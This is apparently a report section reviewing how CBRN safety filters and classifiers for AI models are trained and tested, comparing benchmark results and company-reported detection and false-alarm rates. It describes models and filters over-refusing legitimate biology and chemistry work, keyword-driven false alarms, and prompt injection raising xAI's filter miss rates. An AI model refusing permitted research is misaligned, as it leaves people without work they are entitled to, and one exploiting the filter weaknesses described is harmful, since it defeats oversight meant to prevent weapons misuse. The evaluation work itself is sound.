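GPT-5.5 answered almost every benign question in BioTIER but refused more than half of the benign prompts in RefusalBench. The type of request probably explains much of this difference, since a safeguard can allow students' questions about viruses and still block a working biologist's requests. BioTIER's benign questions tend to be short and conceptual, whereas RefusalBench's prompts are requests for detailed protein-design protocols. The routine tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* also involve laboratory or computational work, and GPT-5.5 or OpenAI's filter refused 44% of them.

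The tests also differ in what they count as legitimate work. One routine task in *BioSecBench-Refusal* is to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles antivenom research. RefusalBench puts a prompt about designing a protein that binds to a staphylococcal toxin in its dual-use group. Refusing both would count as a false alarm in the first benchmark and a correct detection in the second. Under BioTIER, a public chatbot should refuse detailed questions about some methods of virus engineering, although published studies use such methods. Wintermute and colleagues say that their routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that developers may reasonably set different limits.

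Kimi K2.6 refused at least 90% of every kind of prompt in RefusalBench but less than 30% of the hazardous questions in BioTIER. The choice of prompts doesn't convincingly explain so large a gap. The two teams may have used the model through services with different filters, or their software may have handled its output differently.

Detection rates are low in *BioSecBench-Refusal* because the hazards are hidden. A model must work out what the data contain before it can recognize a hazard, whereas in BioTIER the hazard is in the question, where a model that knows enough biology can recognize it. The Opus models refused more than 90% of BioTIER's hazardous questions, but no configuration refused more than 62% of the concealed hazards in *BioSecBench-Refusal*.

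### Reaction to keywords

A safeguard that reacts to keywords blocks harmless work that contains alarming terms and misses hazards described without them. LatchBio's guard test and *BioSecBench-Refusal* both fit this pattern. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* gives "pathogen" and "immune evasion" as examples of terms that appear in routine tasks and are likely to trigger a filter.

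RefusalBench provides some evidence that Anthropic's safeguards don't simply check prompts against a list of forbidden names. When the targets were human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10.1% of the prompts about predicting a protein's structure but 83.6% of those about designing an enzyme. The names of human proteins can't explain this difference between tasks. Weidener and colleagues suggest that the safeguards respond to how directly someone could use the result. They acknowledge that they did not test paraphrases or remove individual words, so the safeguards could still be reacting to other terms, such as those for enzyme design.

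The benchmark's main score can't show whether a filter understands biology. The target protein alone determines which group a prompt belongs to, so a filter with a list of the dual-use targets would separate benign from dual-use prompts perfectly. The same filter would miss hazards in *BioSecBench-Refusal* whenever the dangerous sequence was unnamed.

A classifier can also react to keywords because of how it combines evidence, according to He, Sel and colleagues (2026) in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while it writes. A probe scores each token (a word or part of a word), averages the scores over short stretches of text and combines the averages into one verdict. Many existing probes give the highest-scoring stretches most of the weight, so a few sensitive terms can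 flag a harmless conversation. These false alarms persisted even after developers added a large amount of harmless specialist text to the training data.

He and colleagues changed the calculation to base the verdict on the average of the eight highest-scoring stretches. They also penalized isolated spikes in harmless training conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the new probe's detection rate was about 36% higher than that of earlier probes. This gain did not require better labels, so at least some keyword errors have a cause other than mislabeling. Performance still dropped in long professional conversations full of technical terms.

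### Chemistry

No published chemistry benchmark pairs hidden hazards with legitimate research in this way. The closest is SynthRefusal, which Wang, Tyrin and Boiko used to test 11 models in *onepot-Bench 0* (2026). They work at onepot AI, a company that automates chemical synthesis and has a commercial interest in fewer refusals. The benchmark contains requests for how to make 282 molecules, of which 50 are benign, 50 are chemical warfare agents, and the rest are poisons, explosives, controlled drugs and substances banned in sport. Each request identifies the molecule by name or by one of three technical notations, some of which require chemistry knowledge to recognize.

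At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 refused 97% of the requests for chemical warfare agents and 7% of those for benign molecules. Claude Fable 5 refused 98% and 39%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused nearly everything, including 96% of the benign requests, while DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing. These rates leave out responses in which the model revealed some of the chemistry before refusing or failed to identify the molecule.

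Wang and colleagues also used 201 molecules from a list of designer drugs to test whether models could recognize less familiar compounds. They combined the share of benign requests answered and the share of controlled substances refused into a score from 0% to 100%. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on the main set and 67% on the designer drugs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model recognizes known molecules more than it assesses risk, which would be the chemical equivalent of reacting to keywords. However, some of the designer drugs are not controlled substances, so answering requests about them may be acceptable.

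SynthRefusal's benign requests are all for harmless molecules, so it doesn't show whether safeguards block legitimate work on toxic ones, such as developing antidotes or detecting contamination. Like all the biology tests except LatchBio's guard test, it tests complete AI systems, not separate guard models. Another part of *onepot-Bench 0* provides some evidence of false alarms. Claude Fable 5 refused between 38 and 75 of 800 questions about basic molecular properties, such as weight and number of rings, and refused more at higher reasoning settings. Most of the refused questions were about biologics, which are large molecules used as medicines.

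He and colleagues tested probes and fine-tuned classifiers on chemical weapons. Their harmful examples came from earlier red-teaming of Anthropic's safeguards, and their harmless ones came mostly from public science benchmarks. On a version of AUC that gives more weight to low false-alarm rates, a classifier based on Llama 3.1 scored 82.4% on biology and 66.4% on chemistry. The test sets differ, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean chemistry is harder, but good results in biology can't replace a chemistry test. The researchers did not match the harmful and harmless examples by task or design the test to hide hazards in data.

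Developers can report a refusal score on a shared biology benchmark. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports 64.6% on BioTIER's hazardous questions, the second highest score of 13 models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists chemical, radiological and nuclear topics among its planned extensions.

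## Training data generated from written rules

Some developers now have specialists write rules about what is forbidden and what is permitted, instead of asking annotators to judge individual texts. A language model generates examples for each rule, and each example takes its label from the rule. Nobody has to recognize a dangerous protocol by reading it, so an annotator who doesn't know chemistry can't miss one. But the rules may leave out a hazard, and the model may refuse to write the examples or know too little to write them.

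Published results cover false alarms in more detail than misses. The prototype of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, while a 2026 system refused 0.05%.

### From a rule to a labeled example

Anthropic calls its set of rules a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes one about chemical weapons. It forbids conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any Schedule 1 chemical, and help with evading the controls on Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals. The schedules come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the rules build on decisions that weapons-control experts had already made. For the classifiers on its released models, Anthropic also consulted outside specialists about the most likely routes to a weapon. They included SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte, according to Anthropic's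 *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

The list of permitted content is much longer. It covers ordinary chemistry, such as cosmetics and school laboratory work, and unrelated subjects, such as gardening. It also includes crimes that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as hacking or building a gun, which count as harmless only because this classifier isn't meant to flag them.

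Several permitted topics share words with forbidden ones. For example, the rules forbid help with purifying a Schedule 1 chemical but permit discussion of water purification. The word "purification" therefore appears in both forbidden and permitted examples, so the classifier has to use something else to tell them apart. The table shows the process for these two rules, using invented examples.

| Step | Permitted: the chemistry of water purification | Forbidden: purifying a Schedule 1 chemical |
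|---|---|---|
| A model writes a prompt | A student asks how a city makes river water drinkable | A user asks for help purifying a listed chemical |
| The model writes a response | A general explanation of filtering and disinfection | An answer that provides the help |
| The rule sets the label | Harmless | Harmful |
| Automated tools vary the example | A Spanish translation, a chattier version | The same kinds of changes |

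The model that writes the examples is "helpful-only", meaning its developer trained it to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. It still sometimes refuses, so another model removes refusals from the generated text. Automated tools then translate and paraphrase the examples, change the instructions around them and imitate known ways of disguising a request. These changes are supposed to preserve the meaning, so each new version keeps the original label.

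Sharma and colleagues then add harmless text from other sources, including a fixed set of queries that, according to Anthropic, a contractor produced. They did not take any of the queries from customers' conversations.

The researchers fine-tuned one language model on the combined data to judge prompts and another to judge responses. They then tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attack attempts without exceeding set limits on false alarms. On WildChat, the limits allowed the classifiers to wrongly flag up to 5% of single questions and to raise the refusal rate in longer conversations by up to 0.5 percentage points. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts for measuring excessive refusals, they could raise the refusal rate by up to 5 points.

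OpenAI had tried a simpler form of this method in 2022, when adding too many unchecked GPT-3 texts made its moderation model worse. Anthropic used much stronger generators, filtered their output and wrote detailed rules for harmless as well as harmful content. The method also makes policy mistakes easier to correct, because a developer can edit a rule and generate new examples, whereas changing annotators' instructions may require people to relabel thousands of texts.

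### False alarms in the first system

The prototype used rules covering all CBRN weapons, and Sharma and colleagues deliberately favored detection over convenience. It refused 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. For the improved version, they greatly expanded the list of permitted content, generated more varied training data and adjusted the thresholds. When they applied the new method to the prototype's rules, the false-alarm rate fell to about 1.74%.

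Anthropic then trained classifiers on the chemical-weapons rules alone. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, these raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was smaller than 1.74%, probably in part because the subject is narrower, since a classifier for chemical weapons isn't meant to flag questions about viruses or reactors.

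The fall in the false alarm rate from 44% can't be attributed to better rules alone. Raising a threshold also reduces false alarms, without any change to the training data, and the published results don't separate the two effects.

The average over all traffic also understates the increase in blocking for chemistry. The same classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, about nine times the increase on general traffic. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic exam, and 26% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions.

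Sharma and colleagues suggest that judging advanced chemistry may exceed the classifier's abilities. As evidence, they report that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on such questions at the same level of detection. The rules may also contribute to these false alarms. The published list of permitted chemistry covers mostly everyday, industrial and school subjects, so the training data probably contained few harmless examples that resemble graduate exam questions.

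That cause would be fairly easy to fix. In early experiments, the team identified harmless subjects that a classifier refused too often, added rules permitting them and retrained it, which reduced false alarms. The published results don't include a version with rules for graduate-level chemistry.

### What the harmless rules contribute

Rules for harmless content also help a classifier catch harmful content. When Sharma and colleagues removed all the examples generated from the permitted list but kept the fixed pool of other harmless text, the classifier was much worse at detecting attack attempts. Restoring the examples improved detection by more than 40%.

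A classifier trained on few harmless questions about chemistry gives many such questions high scores. To keep false alarms within the limit, its developer has to raise the threshold for flagging, which lets through hazardous content with moderately high scores. Better harmless examples lower the scores of harmless questions, so the developer can use a lower threshold and catch more hazardous content.

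The permitted list may also help by keeping the classifier from relying on writing style. Without the list, the harmful examples come from a language model and the harmless ones from other sources, so a classifier could partly tell them apart by style, which would be useless on real requests. With the list, the same model writes both kinds of example, so style no longer reveals the label. The researchers did not test this explanation.

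Removing any one group of permitted rules (harmless chemistry, other harmless subjects, or crimes unrelated to chemistry) made the classifiers worse, especially the one that judges responses. No single group mattered most for both classifiers.

More training data and larger models also improved detection substantially, and adding more ways of varying the examples generally helped. Classifiers built on a base model, which has not been trained to behave as an assistant, did better than those built on a model with safety training. Sharma and colleagues suspect that safety training leaves behind a broader definition of harm, such as one that treats all discussion of explosives as dangerous, which conflicts with the narrower rules. If so, judgments from earlier training can persist in a classifier even if no annotator labels its new examples.

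The published experiments leave out two tests that would provide more evidence about misses. One would remove a rule that forbids certain content and measure how often the classifier still catches the hazards that rule covered. The other would train the same model once on annotators' labels and once on rule-based labels for the same subject. The published experiments also measure detection mainly on disguised requests, so they provide little evidence about undisguised, neutral technical text.

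### The 2026 system

Anthropic's later system keeps the rule-based training data but changes how the classifiers work together. A probe checks traffic first and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 without blocking any queries. It would have refused 0.05% of them.

Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. The comparison is loose because the earlier figure comes from 5,000 conversations, an older Claude model and rules that covered only chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design with CBRN rules, which makes the drop about a third. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from something other than the new design, perhaps different thresholds or traffic.

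Two intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates, 0.036% and 0.038%, but needed far more computing power. In red-teaming exercises, nobody found a general method of defeating the 2025 prototype or the final 2026 system, but some participants found such methods for versions in between.

The new system also deals with a labeling problem. A classifier has to score a response while the main model is still writing it, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give harmful instructions, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph toward 0.5.

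A label for a whole exchange can be misleading about its opening, which may be harmless even if the exchange later becomes harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each point in the text a weight proportional to exp(z), where z is the probe's raw harm score averaged over the last 16 tokens. With this weighting, training penalizes the probe very little for a low score on a harmless opening, but heavily for a confident flag in a harmless exchange. The averaging also prevents a single alarming word from causing a flag. Expert labels would not have solved the problem, because an expert's label for a whole exchange is just as misleading about its opening.

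The probe's training labels came from another constitutional classifier, which scored each exchange between 0 and 1. Labels from the rule-based process worked about as well. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. The final score combines the probe with a larger classifier, which may reduce that problem, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report a separate false-alarm rate for scientists. They suggest that future training data should be more like real traffic and include examples aimed at the boundary between permitted and forbidden content.

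### A nuclear classifier based on expert indicators

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier for nuclear weapons content developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. Weapons experts had a more direct role in this classifier than in any guard model whose labeling is documented. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models, then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed it to share the contents with Anthropic.

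Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of test prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied. The agency checked the classifier's scores against the expected labels, and Anthropic used the agency's comments to refine the classifier before repeating the process. The synthetic prompts let the two sides work together without exposing classified information or customers' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 test prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic also used synthetic prompts for training.

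The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that roughly 73% of the prompts were concerning. If the test had about 300 prompts, only around 80 were harmless. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4.6%, which would be far too high for a filter that blocks conversations. The repeated rounds of refinement may also have fitted the classifier to the kind of prompt in the test.

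The classifier raised some false alarms on real traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Another system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that real conversations often fall into gray areas that synthetic data captures poorly.

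The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately concerning. Anthropic gives no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic, so it is unclear how much of the performance on synthetic prompts carried over there.

### Classifiers that read the rules at run time

With gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral, a developer can give the classifier the written policy along with each text instead of building a separate training set. If the policy changes, the classifier can apply the new version to the next text without retraining. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) says this flexibility is useful because the same content may be acceptable in a cybersecurity tool and harmful on a mental-health platform.

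Such a classifier still needs training in how to apply policies. Mistral trained Shieldstral to do this partly on 4.4 million synthetic examples (*Shieldstral*, 2026). A language model receives a harmless text and two similar categories, such as physical violence and kidnapping. It rewrites the text to fit one category but not the other, then writes a yes-or-no question about each. The correct answer is "yes" for the category the new text fits and "no" for the other. Shieldstral can't get both answers right just by learning that the text is unsafe, so it has to use the question.

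To test this skill, Mistral designed a different set of categories and used different language models to write the examples. Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3%. This is a better test than one that reuses the training categories, but language models still wrote the examples using a similar method. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes models that check the behavior of AI agents against rules written by users. The accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter version varied considerably, from 89.3% on one test to 71.8% on the other.

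Applying several policies at once is harder. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 32.5% for the general model it was based on. A text counted as correct only if the model reached the right verdict under every policy. If there were five policies and a model was right 86% of the time on each, independently, it would score about 47%. The larger model could therefore have performed well on individual policies, but OpenAI does not report those results for this test.

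OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subtle subjects and for harms with too few examples to train a good classifier. CBRN weapons fit both descriptions. But the technical report says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled examples can still perform better, and that developers may prefer them for complex risks. Generating examples from written rules is one way to get that many, if their quality is high enough.

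In Anthropic's experiments, training a classifier worked better than only giving a model instructions. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet three versions of a written task description, one with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more attack attempts and added fewer refusals than Sonnet did with any version. However, the description was much shorter than the constitution and told the model to flag anything unintelligible, so a more detailed policy might have done better.

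gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral missed most of the hidden hazards in LatchBio's test, and even a detailed policy might not have helped. OpenAI added no biological data when it trained gpt-oss-safeguard, so the classifier depends on the biological knowledge already in the underlying gpt-oss model.

### Omitted hazards and generator mistakes

A classifier trained on written rules may miss a hazard because no rule covers it. Anthropic trained its classifiers on the routes to CBRN weapons that it considered most important. The company acknowledges that they protect less well against other routes and against threats that would require only a little help. It considers these threats less likely but is unsure.

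Misses of this kind are hard to classify as errors. A classifier that passes content its rules don't cover has applied those rules correctly, but an outside test with a broader definition of hazard will still count a miss. This may have happened in BioTIER with the group of questions that almost every model answered. Better annotators would apply the same incomplete policy, so fixing these misses requires someone to notice the omission and add a rule.

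Rules can also overlap. The forbidden list published by Sharma and colleagues includes how to get access to chemical laboratories and where chemical research is under way. The permitted list includes access to a college laboratory and descriptions of ongoing cancer research. A question about visiting a university's chemistry department could fit either list. An annotator might notice the conflict and ask for guidance, but a model that generates examples one rule at a time would probably produce similar texts with opposite labels.

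In automated red-teaming, a language model invents new attacks and harmless counterparts. Sharma and colleagues left these examples out of the training data for the chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless ones were too close to the forbidden subjects and made the labels noisier. They also found that leftover refusals and off-topic answers could make a classifier worse. For instance, a refusal generated for a forbidden rule would be labelled "harmful" and train the classifier to flag polite refusals.

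Filtering removes mislabeled refusals but doesn't replace the missing examples. If the generator refuses most often on the most dangerous subjects, the final data will contain the fewest examples of those subjects. Sharma and colleagues don't report how the refusals were distributed across subjects.

Gaps in the generating model's knowledge are harder to detect. If the model doesn't know how a difficult laboratory step works and writes something vague or wrong, the text is still labeled "harmful" because it was generated from a rule describing forbidden content. A classifier trained on many such texts learns to recognize poor instructions and may give a low harm score to correct ones in a specialist's wording. The published method includes automated filters for refusals and irrelevant text, but chemists don't review the generated chemistry.

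In the model of annotators' labeling mistakes, r(x) was the rate at which people marked a hazardous text x as safe. As long as the generator follows its instructions, rule-based labels should greatly reduce this rate for neutral technical text, because the label doesn't depend on tone or on anyone's understanding. But r(x) describes only texts in the training data. A specialist's question that the generator would never write has no label, so the classifier has to generalize to it from other examples, just as it would if annotators had never seen such a question.

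Cleaning older datasets can also introduce model judgments. Mistral had a language model check public safety data and removed every example where the model's judgment differed from the existing label. This probably removed many of the annotators' mistakes, but it would also remove a correctly labeled technical hazard if the model didn't recognize it. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* acknowledges that some noise and bias remain in both the public and the synthetic data.

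### Tests written by the same model

Synthetic tests can make a classifier look better than it is. Every language model repeats certain patterns of wording and structure, so if the same model writes the training examples and the test, a classifier can score well by recognizing those patterns.

In BELLS-O, an uncensored Mistral model wrote 380 of the 1,100 harmful requests. In an early run, Ministral 3B, a general model from the same company used as a classifier, caught about 97% of all harmful requests, well ahead of the other systems. Waibl and colleagues suspected that it was recognizing the Mistral model's style. They trained a different model on pairs of human texts and Mistral paraphrases to make Mistral's wording more human, then used it to rewrite the 380 requests. Ministral's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's changed materially.

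Detection fell by three points across all 1,100 requests, which is about 33 additional misses, but 720 of those requests had stayed the same. If all the additional misses were among the 380 rewritten requests, detection of those requests fell by nearly nine points.

The evidence is limited to one model in one early run, and the researchers did not directly test for a recognizable style. Rewriting can also change how obviously harmful a request is, although that should have affected the other systems too. In the final version of the test, Mistral's models no longer had an unusual advantage on the synthetic requests.

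As far as is known, Ministral had not been trained on the BELLS-O generator's output. A classifier trained on thousands of examples from one generator has much more opportunity to learn that generator's style, so the inflation could be larger when the same generator also writes the test. Using a different model to write the test, as Mistral did for Shieldstral, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because language models learn from much of the same text and may share gaps in their knowledge of chemistry.

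The scoring can depend on model-written text too. To judge whether an attack had succeeded, Sharma and colleagues compared the answer with a rubric that a language model had written from an unguarded model's answers. An answer earned points for containing the same details, whether or not they were correct. They found that rubrics sometimes failed to separate general knowledge from usable instructions.

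The automated test contained thousands of attack attempts, but all of them were versions of ten questions about chemical weapons. It therefore gives a precise estimate of how well the classifiers handle those ten questions, but very little information about hazards the questions don't cover.

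## Error rates developers report for their deployed filters

OpenAI and xAI report that their deployed filters catch between 80% and nearly 100% of the hazardous biology and chemistry in their tests. Anthropic publishes more about false alarms than about misses. Each company designs its own tests and rarely gives the number of examples, so the figures don't show whose filter works best.

### How OpenAI's two stages work

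OpenAI's filter has two stages. A fast topic classifier checks whether a text is about a sensitive subject, such as biology, but not whether it is dangerous. Texts on sensitive subjects go to a slower reasoning model called the monitor, which identifies the part of OpenAI's threat taxonomy they belong to, if any, and blocks high-risk answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the version in use in September 2026. An updated version of the topic classifier from earlier releases works alongside classifiers that read the main model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probes do. If any of these classifiers flags a text, the text goes to the monitor, a specially trained model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

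For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds another check on internal activity, which can pause an answer while the main model is still writing it. The answer resumes if a separate check finds nothing harmful, so a false alarm at this point only delays the answer.

### Detection rates for GPT-5.6

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the whole system caught 94.8% of the hazardous biology examples in its test. The rate was 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for the model's responses.

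The overall detection rate is probably higher than the other two because a conversation counts as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the response. If so, and if misses on prompts and responses were independent, both checks would fail on only about 1.3% of conversations (0.123 × 0.103). The system missed 5.2%, about four times as many, which suggests that the two checks tend to miss the same conversations. This could happen if the policy omitted a topic or the monitor lacked knowledge of one.

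The test examples were borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behavior not yet seen in use. Subject-matter experts and OpenAI employees validated them. OpenAI does not report the number of examples or a false-alarm rate.

OpenAI chose difficult examples, so the system probably catches more than 94.8% of blunt requests. But the test conversations taken from real traffic don't include hazards that the classifiers, the investigators and the experts all overlooked, which makes the detection rate look better than it is. The synthetic examples fill this gap only for hazards that somebody has thought of.

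OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that later versions of two GPT-5.6 models use the same safeguards.

### Earlier OpenAI tests

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, reports separate results for the topic classifier and the monitor. The topic classifier caught 96.0% of biology content in a test set that resembled real traffic, with a precision of 73.7%. The labels were synthetic, so a language model probably assigned them. OpenAI had chosen a threshold that would catch at least 95% of biology content, so the detection rate mostly reflects that choice. About a quarter of the flagged texts weren't about biology, but sending them to the monitor only uses extra computing power.

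The monitor caught 83.8% of hazardous examples, with a precision of 64.7%. Biology experts labeled every test example by hand and calibrated their judgments against one another. This is the best-documented use of expert labels in a test of a deployed biology filter. The test labels are not evidence of who labeled the monitor's training data.

More than a third of the monitor's flags in this test were wrong. Calculating its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless examples it flagged, also requires knowing what fraction of the examples were hazardous, which OpenAI doesn't report. The rate would be about 46% if half were hazardous and about 11% if a fifth were. Either rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but the test deliberately included borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

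Multiplying the two detection rates gives an estimate that the whole system caught about 80% of hazards. That estimate is unreliable because the tests used different examples and the topic classifier was tested on biology in general. A detailed request for help with a pathogen is probably easier to recognize as biology than a passing remark about health.

The choice of examples can change the result even for the same monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) repeats the ChatGPT agent figures because the company reused the filter without retesting it. The card also describes a review of 60 examples from outside red-teamers trying to get weapons-related answers from the model. The monitor would have blocked 58, and OpenAI decided that the other two had been wrongly graded as hazardous. By that count, the monitor caught every hazardous example, compared with 83.8% in the earlier test.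 The 58 came from only six groups of similar attempts, so they provide less evidence than 58 unrelated examples would.

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. The technology site Nerdschalk reports that OpenAI's monitor for the models blocked 98.7% of high-risk requests in tests, and that red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours flagging unsafe conversations. OpenAI used the monitor even though, according to the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, neither model reached the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability.

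In chronological order, the detection rates are 98.7%, 83.8% and 94.8%. They measure different things, so the filter could have improved throughout despite the drop to 83.8%. That figure is for the monitor alone on examples chosen partly because an earlier version had missed them, while the 94.8% is for both stages on a broader set.

### What OpenAI counts as a correct block

The high-risk dual-use biology category in OpenAI's taxonomy covers any help that would meaningfully enable someone to design, modify, propagate or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even when the goal is a vaccine or drug. If the monitor blocks a vaccine researcher's request for such help, the test counts the block as correct. Precision therefore measures how well the monitor follows OpenAI's policy, and it can be high even if the monitor blocks a great deal of legitimate research.

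OpenAI acknowledges that its policy may conflict with experts' assessments, because experts don't fully agree about dual-use technologies. OpenAI says the policy errs on the side of caution, and it expects unnecessary refusals to be more likely than leaks.

The GPT-6 Astra card gives a false-alarm rate for the model but not for the filter alone. GPT-6 Astra refused 2.2% of benign biology requests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate of safe responses to severe requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8% between the two models. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

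These refusal rates can greatly understate how often users get blocked, because most of GPT-5.5's refusals in the tests by Wintermute and colleagues came from OpenAI's filter rather than the model.

### xAI's input filters

xAI reports miss rates for biology and chemistry separately. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the input filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests and 0% of restricted chemistry requests, rounded to the nearest percent. The miss rates rose to 20% and 12% when the requests included a prompt injection, which is text written to override a system's instructions.

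The number of requests and the people who labeled them are unknown. The filter results include no false-alarm rate, and a filter that blocked every chemistry question would also have a miss rate of zero. If xAI used 100 requests for each subject, the 95% confidence intervals for the miss rate would run from about 1% to 8.5% for biology and from 0% to 3.7% for chemistry, so the apparent difference between the subjects could be chance.

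A 3% miss rate matches the median in BELLS-O, where the requests were openly worded. xAI's requests were probably openly worded too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says a later version of the filter refuses "almost all direct requests" about restricted chemistry and biology. Neither result shows how well the filter handles hazardous content written in neutral technical language.

xAI's figures cover only part of CBRN. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company names biology as the area of highest concern and says it did not evaluate the model's radiological or nuclear capabilities. OpenAI's filter covers chemical as well as biological risks, but the rates for GPT-5.6 are labeled "biology" only. The chemistry result for Grok 4.1 is therefore unusual, even though little is known about the test behind it.

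### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's most recent figure for Claude Fable 5 is that an update led to 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model. Anthropic doesn't report what share of biology requests triggered a fallback before the update, so this figure doesn't give a false-alarm rate. An 85% reduction would lower a 40% fallback rate to about 6%, or a 10% rate to about 1.5%.

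Anthropic also doesn't separate two causes of the cut. After consulting internal and external experts, it rewrote the classifier's rules to permit more harmless uses, and then retrained the classifier on new data generated from those rules. Some requests now get through because the rules permit them, and others because the classifier is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones.

Anthropic gives no miss rate in the announcement and reports only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. Loosening the rules could have increased misses, and a large fall in fallbacks would not show whether it did.

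Neither Google nor Meta appears to publish a comparable detection rate for the weapons filters on its products. Google uses separate safeguards with Gemini. Meta reports error rates for Llama Guard 4 but doesn't give a separate figure for weapons.

The table shows how differently the companies tested their filters. "Unknown" means that no public description has been identified.

| Filter | Reported result | Test examples | Number of examples | Test labels | False alarms |
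|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, both stages | 94.8% caught | Real traffic, investigations, synthetic | Not reported | Validated by experts and employees | Not reported |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, monitor | 83.8% caught | Past misses and borderline cases | Not reported | Biology experts | Precision of 64.7% |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, topic classifier | 96.0% of biology content caught | Resembled real traffic | Not reported | Synthetic | Precision of 73.7% |
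| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 98.7% blocked | High-risk requests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI, Grok 4.1, biology | 3% missed | Restricted requests | Unknown | Unknown | Not in the filter results |
| xAI, Grok 4.1, chemistry | 0% missed | Restricted requests | Unknown | Unknown | Not in the filter results |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 update | 85% fewer fallbacks | Company tests across its products | Not reported | Not applicable | Relative change only |

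The two xAI rates are the easiest to compare because they describe the same filter at the same time, but the requests behind them may differ in difficulty. OpenAI's 94.8% and xAI's 97% for biology are not comparable, because OpenAI's test contains borderline conversations and xAI's probably contains direct requests. OpenAI's filter may therefore be better despite its lower score.

### Legitimate work that the filters block

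Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could release the model for other uses while it refined the classifier. It expected many false positives. The very high refusal rates that Okonkwo and colleagues found on medical benchmarks were therefore probably due mostly to this policy, not to the classifier misapplying its rules.

Anthropic expected the August update to help most with everyday health and education, such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology. The company also promised healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. These are the clearest examples of harmless work the original filter interrupted.

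The updated filter still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic, this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development for now. Public-health laboratories also depend on virology and toxicology, so the restriction probably affects work on vaccines, diagnostic tests and poisonings. Anthropic notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

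OpenAI restricts similar work for ordinary users. Its examples include troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process. A scientist studying how a respiratory virus spreads could need the same help as someone trying to misuse it.

Public accounts usually describe types of blocked requests rather than individual projects. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent, 16 red-teamers with biosafety-related PhDs reported 25 cases in which the system seemed needlessly cautious in safe biology conversations. They reported only selected conversations, so the count can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. The count also doesn't separate the model's refusals from the filter's blocks.

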